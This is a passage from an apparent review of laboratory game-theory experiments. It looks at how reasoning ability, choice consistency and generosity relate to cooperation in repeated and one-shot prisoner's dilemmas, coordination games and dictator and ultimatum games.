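Proto and colleagues also estimated the share of players using each of several strategies. In the last five games, 87% of the abler students cooperated conditionally, using a strategy such as tit-for-tat or grim trigger. Another 9% cooperated unconditionally and 4% always defected. Among the less able, 53% cooperated conditionally and 44% always defected. Some of this difference reflects practice, because abler students decided faster and played more games in the session. When the experimenters compared the groups after an equal number of games, 21% of the abler students and 43% of the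 less able always defected, a smaller but still large gap.

In further sessions, 110 students played the same game in groups that mixed high and low scorers. Cooperation rose among both, and their earnings converged by the end, so the abler students do not seem to have exploited the others. Only 24% of the lower scorers in these sessions ended up always defecting, about half the share among lower scorers who played only with one another. Proto and colleagues estimate that a student of any given ability earned about 3 points less per round in a less able group than in a mixed one. Much of the apparent difference between individuals therefore comes from the people they played with, which fits both the results for pairs and Jones's averages.

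Sorting students by personality produced a very different pattern from sorting them by ability. Proto and colleagues divided another 114 students by agreeableness, a trait that covers altruism, trust and readiness to cooperate. The more agreeable groups were about 10 points more cooperative in the first round, but the difference was small by the end, excluding one agreeable group in which cooperation collapsed early on. Ability, by contrast, had no visible effect at the start and a large one later.

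### Games without a temptation

Proto and colleagues suspected that ability matters when players must weigh a gain now against a loss later. They tested this by having groups sorted by ability play three other games, all with δ = 0.75.

In a stag hunt, each player chooses stag or hare. If both choose stag, they get 48 each. A player who chooses stag alone gets nothing, and a player who chooses hare always gets 25. Once both are choosing stag, a player who switches immediately earns less, so neither has to think about the future to keep choosing stag. In a battle of the sexes, the players earn something only if they settle on one of two outcomes. Each outcome gives 48 to one player and 25 to the other, and the two outcomes favor different players. The fair solution is to take turns getting the 48, and a player who refuses to give way when it is the other's turn gets nothing that round.

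The third game adds a compromise option to the battle of the sexes. If both players compromise, they get 48 each. If only one compromises, that player gets 12 and the other gets 52. If neither does, they get 10 each. As in the prisoner's dilemma, a player can gain now by breaking an arrangement that is worth more over time.

| Game | Does breaking the arrangement pay at once? | Gap between abler and less able groups |
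|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Yes, 2 points | Large, after early games |
| Battle of the sexes with compromise | Yes, 4 points | Clear, after the opening |
| Stag hunt | No, it costs 23 points | None |
| Battle of the sexes | No, it costs the whole payoff | None in how often players coordinated |

The stag hunt is a weak test because almost everyone chose stag, leaving little room for a gap between the groups. The battle of the sexes is a better test because players in both groups often failed to coordinate. Abler groups discovered turn-taking somewhat sooner and used it more, but once a pair was taking turns, players in both groups kept to it about equally well. Similarly, Al-Ubaydli and colleagues found that their students' Raven scores did not predict how often the students chose stag in a ten-round stag hunt. These results are what one would expect if abler people were better at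 giving up a small gain now for a larger one later, and they count against the idea that abler people are simply better at every two-player game.

### The same game with a shorter future

Proto and colleagues ran the prisoner's dilemma again with δ = 0.5. They kept the payoffs the same, so the effect of the shorter future can be seen on its own.

By the formulas in the previous section, cooperation should have been possible at both δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.75. With these payoffs, g is 2/23 and ℓ is 13/23. Grim trigger is therefore an equilibrium when δ is at least 2/25, or 0.08, and cooperation is risk dominant when δ is at least 15/38, or about 0.39. Both values of δ exceed both thresholds. At δ = 0.75, a player choosing between grim trigger and always defecting should cooperate if she thinks there is at least a 16% chance that her partner is playing grim trigger. At δ = 0.5, that chance must be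 at least 38%.

Even so, cooperation mostly failed. In the less able groups, it started at about 50% and fell to very low rates. In three of the four abler groups, it declined or held roughly steady, at rates similar to those of the less able groups. In *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018), the same three economists reported no difference between the groups at the lower δ.

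The data are less clear-cut than that. Cooperation rose in the fourth abler group, and the rates in the two halves are similar only if that group is left out. The experimenters call it an anomaly, but the game has both a cooperative and an uncooperative equilibrium, so some groups might end up at one and some at the other. Four groups are too few to tell whether abler players have no advantage at δ = 0.5 or occasionally manage to cooperate. The experiment does establish that ability reliably produced cooperation at δ = 0.75 but not at δ = 0.5.

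This fits poorly with the simplest version of the foresight explanation, in which abler players work out that cooperation is an equilibrium and then play it. Players who reasoned like that would have cooperated at both values of δ, and the test for risk dominance would have led them to the same choice. They also would not have needed practice games at δ = 0.75 before cooperating more than less able players.

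Proto and colleagues calculated what each strategy would earn per round against the mix of strategies in the player's own group, and these earnings suggest what the students may have been doing instead.

| Group | Share always defecting, first five games | Share always defecting, last five games | Points per round from always defecting, last five games | Points per round from conditional cooperation, last five games |
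|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abler, δ = 0.75 | 39% | 4% | 32.7 | 46.9 |
| Less able, δ = 0.75 | 37% | 44% | 29.0 | 36.4 |
| Abler, δ = 0.5 | 49% | 60% | 30.0 | 30.2 |
| Less able, δ = 0.5 | 53% | 77% | 27.9 | 25.2 |

At δ = 0.75, conditional cooperation earned more in both groups, and the abler students moved to it almost completely. Many of the less able went on defecting at a cost of about 7 points a round. At δ = 0.5 the abler students had nothing to choose between the two strategies by the end, and among the less able, defecting earned more. (The 60% for the abler groups includes the group in which cooperation rose. The estimates at δ = 0.5 are so imprecise that the difference between 60% and 77% could be chance.)

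These earnings depend on how the other players had already come to play, so they can't fully explain how each group came to play that way. Early play helps explain it. In the first five games, roughly half the players in the shorter game were always defecting. Against an even mix of conditional cooperators and constant defectors, conditional cooperation earns 2 points a round more than always defecting when δ = 0.5, and nearly 7 points more when δ = 0.75. Half of all games at δ = 0.5 end after a single round, and in those games defecting always earns more. A student learning from results at δ = 0.5 would have had to notice that conditional cooperation earned slightly more on average, even though defecting often earned more in individual games.

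So the evidence favours a looser kind of foresight. Abler players seem to learn sooner what pays with the people they are playing, and they stick to it when tempted by a small gain. Their extra cooperation still depends on a long enough future, as instrumental reciprocity requires. A general inclination to cooperate should have raised their cooperation at δ = 0.5 as well, and Proto and colleagues conclude that their abler students had no such inclination. But the gap in cooperation between abler and less able players can fade well before the future becomes too short for cooperation to be rational.

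### When players know who is abler

The students in the mixed sessions did not know their partners' scores. Outside a laboratory, people usually have some idea of how clever the other person is. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, tested whether having this information changes how people play. One hundred students in Germany took a 36-puzzle Raven test and then played 26 prisoner's dilemmas totalling 92 rounds, with the same payoffs as before and δ = 0.75. In half of the design, each player saw a line on the screen with a dot for her own score and a band showing roughly where her partner's lay. The experimenters matched players so that their scores always differed by at least one point. The other students played without this information.

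Disclosure lowered cooperation. Lambrecht and colleagues focused on the first round of each game, before the partner has done anything to respond to. Over the whole session, disclosure cut the odds of cooperating in that round by about 70%. Odds are the chance of cooperating divided by the chance of defecting, so the rate itself changed less. Around the tenth game, it was about 15 percentage points lower with disclosure. The effect was stronger when the two scores were further apart.

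The abler partners were responsible for most of the drop in cooperation when scores were disclosed. When a student could see that she had the higher score, her odds of cooperating in the first round were more than 75% lower than those of higher scorers who had no such information. The less able partners more often cooperated while their partner defected, which earned them only 12 points. In later games the abler students cooperated about as much as students did without disclosure, apparently because they learned that defecting was costing them money.

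The abler students may have defected because they hoped to exploit a partner who would not see what was happening. They may also have expected a less able partner to defect or bungle the cooperation, and wanted to protect themselves. Lambrecht and colleagues at first described the abler students as trying to earn more by not cooperating, but in the version published in 2024 they write that these students trust less able partners less.

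Neither motive was a good reason to defect with these payoffs. A student who defected against a partner who never retaliated would earn only 50 points a round, compared with 48 for cooperating. A 16% chance of meeting a grim-trigger player is enough to make cooperation the better bet, so defecting made sense only for a very distrustful student. In the earlier experiment at Warwick, more than half of the less able students played conditional strategies even in the groups where cooperation did worst. The abler students in Germany seem to have misjudged their partners, then corrected the mistake after playing more games.

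Abler players did not always use their position to take more. Lambrecht and colleagues ran two versions of the battle of the sexes with another 330 students. When coordinating paid one player 48 and the other 25, disclosing the players' scores reduced the odds of coordination by almost 20%, because abler players held out for the outcome they preferred. When the payoffs were 48 and 12, disclosure did not significantly reduce coordination, and pairs settled more often on the outcome that favoured the less able player. Lambrecht and colleagues conjecture that the difference in scores and the very unequal payoffs together gave both players an obvious way to decide who should give in.

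The prisoner's dilemma result is the most relevant to dealings between unequal minds. An abler player has less reason to cooperate, however long play may continue, if she doubts that her partner will return cooperation or punish defection. In Lambrecht and colleagues' experiment, this doubt was mostly mistaken, and a few dozen rounds were enough to correct it because the less able students stopped cooperating with people who took advantage of them. A much weaker partner would have no effective way to retaliate and so could not correct the doubt this way.

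## Is the cause a grasp of incentives, fewer mistakes or kinder motives?

The abler students at Warwick learned sooner that conditional cooperation earned more, and they kept cooperating despite small temptations to defect. Learning this takes some understanding of the game, but a player can keep cooperating simply by avoiding mistakes. If fewer mistakes account for part of the extra cooperation, or if abler people are also kinder, it is too strong to say that they cooperate *only* because they see that it benefits them. These explanations are hard to separate because experimenters see only the moves and have to infer each player's intentions.

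### Two ways to get a strategy wrong

A player using grim trigger has to remember whether she is still cooperating or has begun to punish. After each round she updates this based on her partner's move, then makes the move her strategy prescribes. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022), in *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, distinguish mistakes in these two steps. A transition error is a failure to update correctly, such as missing a partner's defection or starting to punish a partner who has cooperated. An action error is a move that the strategy does not prescribe, made by a player who has kept track of the game correctly. They attribute transition errors mainly to limited working memory and action errors to carelessness.

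The two errors can look different in the data. A grim-trigger player who defects through an action error intends to cooperate in the next round, while one who has wrongly begun to punish will keep defecting. With tit-for-tat, the errors look the same after the opening round, because the player's next move depends only on the partner's last one. A player who always defects has nothing to keep track of, so they can make only action errors.

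Proto and colleagues estimate strategies by splitting each person's play into blocks of five games. For each of four strategies (always defect, always cooperate, grim trigger and tit-for-tat), they work out which combinations of errors could have produced the player's moves. They then choose the strategy under which those moves are most probable. Longer blocks would make the strategies easier to tell apart, but players would also be more likely to change strategy within a block. Many five-game blocks fit two strategies equally well. In 85% of the blocks where grim trigger fitted best, tit-for-tat fitted just as well. It is therefore easier to estimate how often people err than to identify which error they made.

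### Mixing abler and less able players

In Heidelberg, 214 students played up to 42 games with the Warwick payoffs and δ = 0.75. About half played in sessions sorted by their scores on a 36-puzzle Raven test, and the rest played in sessions that mixed high and low scorers. The experimenters did not tell the students how the groups were formed.

In the first 20 games, players in the less able sessions cooperated about 22% less often than players in the mixed sessions and earned about 5.6 points less per round. Players in the abler sessions cooperated about 10% more often than those in the mixed sessions and earned about 2.5 points more. Mixing therefore helped less able students more than it hurt abler ones, and average earnings were higher in the mixed sessions. After the twentieth game, the abler sessions no longer did significantly better than the mixed ones, but the less able sessions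 were still as far behind.

Average error rates were mostly between 2% and 10%. Higher scorers made fewer errors of both kinds, though the evidence was stronger for transition errors. But error rates also depended on students' partners. Less able students made fewer action errors in mixed sessions than they did among themselves, and their error rates in mixed sessions did not differ significantly from those of their more able partners.

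Proto and colleagues suggest that the less able students may have paid more attention because the more able ones punished them more. After a partner defected, more able students were less likely to cooperate in the next round in mixed sessions than in sessions with only other more able students. They had not seen anyone's test score, so they must have been reacting to how their partners played.

Errors also change which strategies are worth playing. Two grim-trigger players who never err earn the cooperative payoff in every round, but if they can lose track of the game, any slip may set off a punishment. Always defecting requires no tracking and remains the best reply to itself at every error rate. In Proto and colleagues' theoretical model, a higher error rate therefore makes a group more likely to move towards constant defection, and at high enough rates no other strategy survives. The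 data fit this pattern. In sessions with less able students, the share who always defected began above 40% and levelled off just above 20%. In the more able and mixed sessions, almost everyone ended up playing grim trigger or tit-for-tat.

If this is right, some people who always defect understand their situation well and are responding to partners who often make mistakes. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the people who always defected in Warwick's less able groups would have earned more at δ = 0.75 by cooperating conditionally.

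Opening moves don't cleanly separate understanding from accuracy either. Students in Heidelberg were more likely to open with cooperation if their earlier partners had done so. In a group where mistakes often disrupt cooperation, players may therefore learn to open with defection, even if they understand the incentives as well as anyone else. In the first round, before players had learned anything from a partner, ability did not predict who cooperated.

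### People who choose consistently

In *Rationality and Cooperation*, Moghaddasi Kelishomi, Sgroi and Sofianos (2026) tried to measure reliable decision-making separately from intelligence. At the University of Nottingham, 256 people solved 12 Raven puzzles and then chose 25 times how to divide points between two accounts. Each account had a 50% chance of being the one that paid out. The exchange rate between points in the two accounts changed from choice to choice.

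A person with stable preferences should not prefer one division to another in one choice and reverse that preference in the next. She also should not put more points into the account where points cost more, since both accounts are equally likely to pay. The experimenters gave each person a consistency score between 0 and 1, roughly the share of the budget that the person did not waste through such choices. They call this trait rationality, but "consistency" is a plainer name for what they measured.

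The participants then played 30 prisoner's dilemmas, again with the Warwick payoffs and δ = 0.75. Each played only with people from the same quarter of the consistency ranking. The most consistent quarter did not differ significantly from the rest in the first round, but over all the games they cooperated about 21 percentage points more and earned about 5 points more per round. By the later games, they cooperated nearly 80% of the time and everyone else about 50%.

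Moghaddasi Kelishomi and colleagues estimated errors by the Heidelberg method.

| | Less consistent, first half | Less consistent, second half | Most consistent, first half | Most consistent, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action errors | 12.5% | 8.5% | 8.5% | 2.4% |
| Transition errors | 3.9% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Share always defecting | 39% | 40% | 22% | 15% |

These differences add up quickly when two people have to cooperate. If two players mean to cooperate for four rounds, the average length of these games, and each makes action errors 8.5% of the time, about 49% of their games will have no errors. With an error rate of 2.4%, about 82% will have none.

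Moghaddasi Kelishomi and colleagues conclude that consistency reduces action errors while intelligence reduces transition errors. The evidence for the first claim is good, since the gap in action errors is large and grew with practice. The second claim is less secure. It comes from the Heidelberg experiment, where abler students made fewer errors of both kinds. In Nottingham, the most consistent players also made about half as many transition errors as the others in the second half. Moghaddasi Kelishomi and colleagues treat that difference as minor, although it is statistically significant.

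They explain the overlap by noting that intelligence and consistency are mildly correlated, so in an experiment that measures only intelligence, some of its apparent effect may come from consistency. Consistent people also played only with one another, so the 21-point gap combines the effect of being consistent with the effect of having consistent partners.

Moghaddasi Kelishomi and colleagues cite an experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck as evidence that inconsistent choices are mistakes, rather than a sign that people don't care about the rules they break. Participants said which rules of choice they wanted to follow, then often broke them. When they could reconcile their choices with the rules, they changed the choice to fit the rule in 47% of cases and gave up the rule in 13%.

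### Playing against a machine

When two people play each other, a surprising move can come from a mistake, from kindness or from doubt about what the partner will do. Kindness and doubt should matter little in Duffy and colleagues' games, because participants played a computer that they knew used grim trigger, and the screen displayed its next move before they chose. Mutual cooperation earned 75 points, mutual defection 30, and defecting on a cooperator 120. The best policy was therefore to cooperate in every round when δ was above (120 − 75)/(120 − 30) = 0.5 and to defect in every round when it was below.

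Only 2% of the 100 students in the main experiment followed this policy perfectly, as did 1% of 149 online workers and 3% of another 101 students who played longer games. Allowing for mistakes in about one choice in twenty raises these figures only to 5%, 3% and 8%.

Most people did cooperate more when future rounds were more likely. In the main experiment, the share of students who opened with cooperation rose from 10% at δ = 0.1 to 76% at δ = 0.7. This is a stronger response than people usually show with human partners, presumably because the students did not have to guess what the machine would do. The rise was gradual, with no jump at the threshold above which cooperating earned more. At δ = 0.4, where defecting earned more, over half of both the students and the online workers still opened with cooperation.

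Duffy and colleagues measured ability with seven questions from the cognitive reflection test, in which the first answer that comes to mind tends to be wrong. The test measures a reflective style of thinking, which partly overlaps with what Raven's matrices measure. People with higher scores did not cooperate more overall, but they earned more and adjusted better to δ. Among the online workers, raising δ from 0.1 to 0.7 increased cooperation by 63 percentage points for those with at least five correct answers and by 33 points for the rest. Among the students, the increases were 73 and 62 points.

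Lower scorers who described themselves as patient in everyday life cooperated more than those who did not, even though patience should not have mattered. The evidence for this was weaker among the online workers. Patience did not predict what higher scorers did. This fits Duffy and colleagues' model, in which less able players rely more on habit.

Mistakes are also easier to count in this experiment than in games between people. A player who cooperates after defecting may be trying to make peace with a human partner, but against grim trigger the move only loses points. Just over half of the students and just over half of the online workers did this at least once, even though they had passed a quiz on the rules. Higher scorers did it in fewer games.

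So smarter players respond better to incentives and make fewer outright errors, even when their choices affect no one else. Their grasp of incentives partly explains how they behave in repeated games, but they sometimes cooperate even when there is no future to protect.

### Does kindness explain the rest?

Kindness could still matter when the partner is a person. *Who cooperates in repeated games* (Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand, 2014) tested this with 278 participants, mostly students around Boston, who played with δ = 7/8. To cooperate, a player paid 2 units to give the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 units, depending on the session. The computer reversed one move in eight at random. When the partner received only 3 units, the only equilibrium was for both players to always defect, but the larger benefits allowed cooperative equilibria.

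Afterwards, participants played a dictator game in which they could share $6 with a stranger, and 45% gave something. When cooperation could not be an equilibrium, givers cooperated an estimated 16 percentage points more than people who gave nothing. The gap was only 4 points, and not statistically significant, when cooperation could be an equilibrium. The difference between these two gaps is significant only after controlling for characteristics such as age and gender. In the sessions with larger benefits, people who gave nothing were, if anything, less likely than givers to always defect.

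Dreber and colleagues also calculated how players would behave if they cared about their partner's earnings. If players valued each unit their partner earned at 0.22 of a unit of their own, that would roughly explain the cooperation in sessions with the smallest benefit. But the same degree of kindness predicts far more cooperation than occurred when the benefit was 8 units. In those sessions, 23% of players always defected, although this earned them about 30% less than the most profitable strategy. Kindness cannot explain why people cooperate less than would earn them the most.

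The participants' own accounts also suggest that self-interest mattered more than kindness. When asked why they cooperated after various outcomes, between 75% and 83% rated their long-run earnings as a more important reason than helping the partner. Still, people who said they wanted to avoid upsetting the partner cooperated more, and Dreber and colleagues do not rule out more complicated motives, such as rewarding a partner's good intentions.

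They did not give their participants a reasoning test, so they could not check whether abler people are kinder. Other experiments offer some indirect evidence. The abler and less able halves at Warwick had similar personalities, and in Heidelberg ability did not predict cooperation in the first round. A kinder person would presumably have cooperated from the start, without first learning that it paid. Kindness is therefore a poor explanation for the gap that develops between abler and less able players in long games, though it may affect how some individuals play.

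### Why accuracy does not make a player trustworthy

Making fewer mistakes helps a player carry out any plan, including a plan to defect at the right moment. Suppose a player faces a grim-trigger partner for exactly ten rounds and plans to cooperate in the first nine and defect in the last. If she makes action errors 8.5% of the time, as the less consistent players in Nottingham did in the second half, she makes all ten moves as planned in about 41% of games. At the most consistent players' error rate of 2.4%, she does so in about 78%. The chances are the same for a player who plans to cooperate in all ten rounds. An observer who saw either player cooperate for nine rounds could conclude that she was competent, but not that she would cooperate in the tenth.

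Many of the people who played against the computer cooperated for a while and then defected for the rest of the game. They did not know when the game would end, but apparently guessed that it was about to. Duffy and colleagues call this "end-timing". In the main experiment, 78% of the students and 69% of the online workers did it at least once, and it became more common with practice.

Some of these defections may have been slips, but not all look accidental. In an earlier draft, Duffy and colleagues identified seven students who had defected this way in at least seven games. Only one of the seven ever made the obvious error of cooperating after defecting.

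Abler players seem to use end-timing more. After allowing for δ and earlier defections, cooperation was 28 percentage points lower in the fourth round than in the first among students with higher reflection scores, and about 10 points lower among those with lower scores. The online workers showed a similar contrast. However, the evidence is only suggestive, because the number of games in which a person used end-timing did not clearly rise with the score.

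Players' guesses about when the game will end also complicate the error estimates from games between people. None of the four strategies in the Heidelberg method includes such guesses, so the method will often count a deliberate late defection as an error. If abler players defect this way more often, they make even fewer real errors than the estimates suggest.

In the games against the computer, such gambles lost points on average. With δ = 0.7, a player who defected gained 45 points at once but gave up 45 in every later round. Since 2.33 more rounds followed on average, the expected loss was 105 points, or 60 more than the gain. A player who knows which round is the last can defect in that round, gain 45 points and lose nothing later. Duffy and colleagues note that the best plan against grim trigger is then to cooperate in every round but the last.

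## Do abler players still cooperate more when the game is played once?

One-shot games have no later rounds to protect. If abler people cooperate more in repeated games only because they think ahead, they should cooperate no more than others in one-shot games, and perhaps less. They should still cooperate more if they have kinder motives.

### The same students with and without a future

At Universitat Jaume I in Spain, 162 students played both one-shot and repeated prisoner's dilemmas. They had earlier solved abstract reasoning puzzles and, in a dictator game, decided how much of €10 to give to a stranger. The experimenters split them at the median on both measures into four groups and, without telling them, matched students only within their own group. Each student played ten one-shot games with randomly drawn partners, then three ten-round games, each with one new partner.

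In the one-shot games, each player got €20 if both cooperated and €10 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got €28 and the other got nothing. Each round of the longer games paid a tenth of these amounts.

The table gives the estimated effects of reasoning ability and dictator-game generosity on the log odds of cooperating.

| | One-shot games | First repeated game | Second repeated game | Third repeated game |
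|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each further puzzle solved | −0.09 | +0.06 | +0.04 | 0.00 |
| Each further euro given away | +0.20 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.04 |

Of the estimates, only −0.09, +0.06 and +0.20 are statistically significant. The abler half of the students solved about ten more puzzles than the other half, a difference that multiplies the odds of cooperating by about 0.4 in the one-shot games and by about 1.8 in the first repeated game. Abler students were therefore less likely to cooperate when the game was played once and more likely to when it was repeated, as the foresight explanation requires.

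Before each choice, the students predicted what their partner would do and earned money for accurate predictions. Abler students expected less cooperation than others in the one-shot games but not in the repeated ones, and their predictions were more often right in the first four one-shot games. The −0.09 estimate already adjusts for how much cooperation each student expected, so this pessimism does not explain it. Among students with the same expectations, the abler ones still cooperated less, as we would expect if they understood the game better.

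Students cooperated while expecting their partner to defect in only 1.5% of one-shot decisions among the less generous and 2.8% among the more generous. These percentages are low partly because cooperation of any kind became rare in the later one-shot games. A student who cooperated with a partner she expected to cooperate gave up the extra €8 she could have earned by defecting. That comes close to intrinsic reciprocity, though some students may have adjusted their predictions to justify their choices.

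Generosity and ability had opposite effects on cooperation in the one-shot games, and students who were both abler and more generous cooperated about as much as students who were neither. In the repeated games, generosity had no detectable effect, much as Dreber and colleagues found when cooperation could be an equilibrium.

The design's main weakness is that everyone played the one-shot games first. The gap between abler and less able students was already there in the first game, so practice cannot have produced it. The positive estimate for the first repeated game is less certain, because the students had already played ten games and the abler ones may have learned more from them. The change from −0.09 to +0.06 could therefore reflect experience as well as the prospect of more rounds.

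The one-shot gap was also short-lived. When each game is analysed separately, abler students cooperated significantly less only in the first two. Between the fifth and ninth games, cooperation fell to zero at some point in three of the four groups, all except the generous but less able students. Most of the less able students seem to have taken a few games to notice what the abler ones saw at once.

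*Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game* reports a second laboratory experiment with an effect in the same direction. It offers an evolutionary explanation, in which human ancestors would rarely have met the features of the laboratory game that make defecting rational, and abler people grasp those features more readily.

### Truck drivers who repaid strangers

The main evidence on the other side is the experiment with trainee truck drivers that Pinker cites. Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2009), in *Cognitive skills affect economic preferences, strategic behavior, and job attachment*, had about 1,000 trainees at an American trucking company play a sequential prisoner's dilemma. Each player started with $5. The first mover could send all of it or nothing, and the second mover could then send back anything from $0 to $5. The experimenters doubled any money sent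 in either direction. Every trainee chose a move for both roles, stating in advance how much he would return as second mover if the first mover sent $5 and if he sent nothing. The pairs were anonymous and played once.

Abler trainees were more likely to send the $5. They also returned more to a first mover who had sent money, and less to one who had not. Proto and colleagues point out that this is the opposite of what one would expect if abler people played closer to the theoretical equilibrium. In that equilibrium, a selfish second mover returns nothing, and a selfish first mover who foresees this sends nothing.

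The first movers' behaviour is easier to explain. Sending $5 was a good investment, because second movers returned $3.73 on average, which was doubled to $7.46. Abler trainees forecast other people's moves more accurately and were more willing to take a risk when the odds favoured them.

Burks and colleagues checked how far differences in attitude to risk and expected repayment explain the first moves. The highest scorers were an estimated 28 percentage points more likely to send the money than the lowest scorers. Controlling for those differences reduced the gap to 21 points, which was significant only at the 10% level. A few survey questions measure expectations imperfectly, so some of the remaining 21 points may still reflect better forecasting, and the first moves may not involve kindness at all.

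Forecasting cannot explain why abler trainees returned more money as second movers. A trainee deciding what to return after receiving $5 already knew what his partner had done and that the partner could not respond, so he lost whatever he returned.

The effect is small, however. The correlation between test scores and the amount returned after a $5 transfer was 0.09, so ability accounts for less than 1% of the variation. The correlation with the amount returned after receiving nothing was stronger, at −0.17. Ability was therefore more closely associated with keeping money from people who had sent nothing, which cost the trainees nothing, than with rewarding people who had sent $5.

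Intrinsic reciprocity fits this pattern better than a general wish to help, because it depends on how the partner has behaved. The experimenters doubled returns, so someone who wanted to raise the pair's total earnings would have sent money back in both cases, but abler trainees sent back less in one of them. Personality may also play a part. In another paper on truck drivers, Burks and others found that agreeableness and cognitive ability each helped explain how people treated their partners.

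Habit could produce the same moves. Raihani and Bshary (2015), in *Why humans might help strangers*, describe the view that people help in one-shot games because human psychology evolved mostly among acquaintances who met repeatedly. This view usually suggests that less able people carry the habit into the laboratory. But Burks and colleagues suggest that abler people may be better at acquiring habits and norms of reciprocity. The setting would have encouraged such habits, since the trainees played in groups of 20 to 30 at the company's own school and were all starting work for the same employer. They knew that their partner was a colleague, but not which one.

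The experiment cannot show whether abler people were following a learned norm or wanted to repay kindness, but in either case they gave up money with no prospect of a future reward. Although the amounts were small, this is evidence against the claim that they cooperate *only* because they foresee a benefit.

The results from the Spanish students and the American trainees conflict less than they appear to. The trainees underestimated one another, expecting on average that half of first movers would send money when 67% did, so those who forecast more accurately expected more cooperation. Cooperation was scarce among the Spanish students, so more accurate forecasts there were more pessimistic. Better judgement of other people should therefore raise cooperation among trusting people and lower it among distrustful ones. The order of moves also matters. Second movers in the trucking experiment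 knew whether their partner had been kind before they responded, whereas a player who moves at the same time as her partner has to guess.

Even so, differences in forecasting do not reconcile the two experiments completely. The Spanish estimate allowed for expectations and was still negative.

### When the other person cannot refuse

The ultimatum game is like the dictator game, except that the recipient, called the responder, can reject the proposer's offer, in which case neither gets anything. Both games last a single round, but only the ultimatum game gives a selfish proposer a reason to share, because the responder may reject a low offer and leave her with nothing.

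Some people behave like this selfish player. *In Search of Homo economicus* (Yamagishi et al., 2014) reports that 31 of 446 residents of the Tokyo suburbs kept all their money in every game they played. The games were dictator games and prisoner's dilemmas. In the prisoner's dilemmas, cooperating meant giving the partner all one's money, which then doubled (Dolan, 2014, *Scientists go looking for an actual 'Homo economicus'*). These 31 had high IQs and tended to deliberate before deciding. Another 39 were almost as selfish, but they seem to have acted on impulse.

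We can infer little about clever people in general from this result, because even if all 31 were in the abler half of the sample, they would make up only 14% of that half. The result also shows that people reach selfish choices in more than one way, so a selfish choice in a one-shot game is not in itself a sign of careful reasoning.

In *Cortical thickness of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex predicts strategic choices*, Yamagishi, Takagishi and colleagues (2016) scanned the brains of 411 people who had played both the dictator game and the ultimatum game, and measured strategic reasoning in 386 of them. Better strategic reasoners gave less in the dictator game, but neither more nor less in the ultimatum game. People in whom a region at the front of the brain that researchers associate with self-control was thicker showed the same pattern. Yamagishi and colleagues conclude that people's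 first impulse is to share, and that good reasoners restrain it when their choice has no further consequences.

Inaba, Inoue and colleagues (2018), in *Preference and strategy in proposer's prosocial giving in the ultimatum game*, found something similar with 121 students at Hokkaido University, using three questions from the cognitive reflection test. Out of 1,000 yen, the students gave an average of 271 as dictators and offered 403 as proposers in the ultimatum game. Students with higher reflection scores gave less as dictators, with a correlation of −0.29. The correlation with ultimatum offers was −0.18, which is not far from the dictator result, though it fell just short of statistical significance. A direct test of whether reflection scores predicted the difference between what a student gave in the two games was also borderline. The difference was clearer when the students were divided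 into high and low scorers, but everyone played the dictator game first, which may have affected their ultimatum offers.

Inaba and colleagues also ran an ultimatum game in which a lottery replaced half of the proposers' offers. Proposers knew this, and knew that responders could not tell whether a low offer was deliberate. Offers fell from 403 to 355 yen. More and less reflective students cut their offers by about the same amount, so taking advantage of the responders' uncertainty did not require being unusually reflective.

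The results from older adults are less clear. In *The effect of cognitive ability and ageing on sender behavior* (Kawamura and Ogawa, 2018), 208 people in and around Osaka played as dictators and another 117 as proposers, each with 2,000 yen to divide. Dictators gave about 22 yen less, and proposers offered about 19 yen more, for each additional Raven puzzle they solved out of 16. Both estimates are significant only at the 10% level.

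The highest-scoring dictators, who solved at least 12 puzzles, gave about 230 yen more than the general trend implies. That is roughly what someone who solved only one puzzle gave. Kawamura and Ogawa suggest that stronger reasoning leads some people to the selfish choice and others to an altruistic one. If that is right, it would be a mistake to extend the trend among average people to the very able.

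Several studies find no link between ability and ultimatum offers. Kawamura and Ogawa cite Brandstätter and Güth (2002), who found that intelligence had no significant effect on bargaining. *Short- and long-run goals in ultimatum bargaining* reports that the number of correct answers to five mathematical questions did not predict how close people's offers came to an equal split, although an equal split would have earned them the most. If abler people were reliably better at seeing what benefits them, their offers should have been closer to equal. There is better evidence that abler people give less to people who cannot refuse.

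The responder in an ultimatum game also moves last. Rejecting a stingy offer costs the responder money and cannot improve the proposer's later behaviour, so it is a hostile form of intrinsic reciprocity. *Cognitive Control and Individual Differences in Economic Ultimatum Decision-Making* found that people with more cognitive control accepted unequal splits more often, and a review, *Characterizing Ultimatum Game responders*, describes similar findings for reflection and cognitive ability. But in *Short- and long-run goals in ultimatum bargaining*, abler responders held out for larger offers, against their financial interest.

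Among the truck drivers, the abler ones distinguished more sharply between kind and unkind partners. But in Inaba and colleagues' study, the student responders who scored low on the reflection test were more sensitive to whether someone had meant to treat them badly. When a low offer might have come from the lottery, they lowered the smallest offer they would accept by 111 yen, while high scorers lowered theirs by only 46. The tests, games and people all differed, so either result could be specific to its setting, but together they don't support a simple rule that abler people are more reciprocal or less.

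Reflection does not always make people colder. *Angels and Demons* describes a study by Corgnet and colleagues in which more reflective students in the United States were less attached to equality but also less spiteful. The researchers called them "mildly altruistic". Such a person might be unwilling to share money just to make two people equal, or to destroy it just to stop someone else from getting ahead.

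### Does thinking longer make people less cooperative?

All of this evidence compares people of different ability, who also differ in schooling, income and many other ways. Experimenters cannot assign ability at random, but they can randomly vary how long people have to think. If reflection lets abler people notice that a game will not be repeated, rushing people should make them cooperate more in one-shot games.

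David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported this in 2012. Their best-known experiments used a public goods game, in which four players each decide how much money to put into a common pot. The pot grows and the players share it equally. If the pot doubles, each dollar contributed returns only 50 cents to the contributor, so a selfish player gives nothing. But the group does best if everyone gives everything. People who had to decide within ten seconds contributed more than people who had to wait before deciding. Rand and his colleagues explained the result with the social heuristics hypothesis, in which people cooperate out of habit unless they stop to think.

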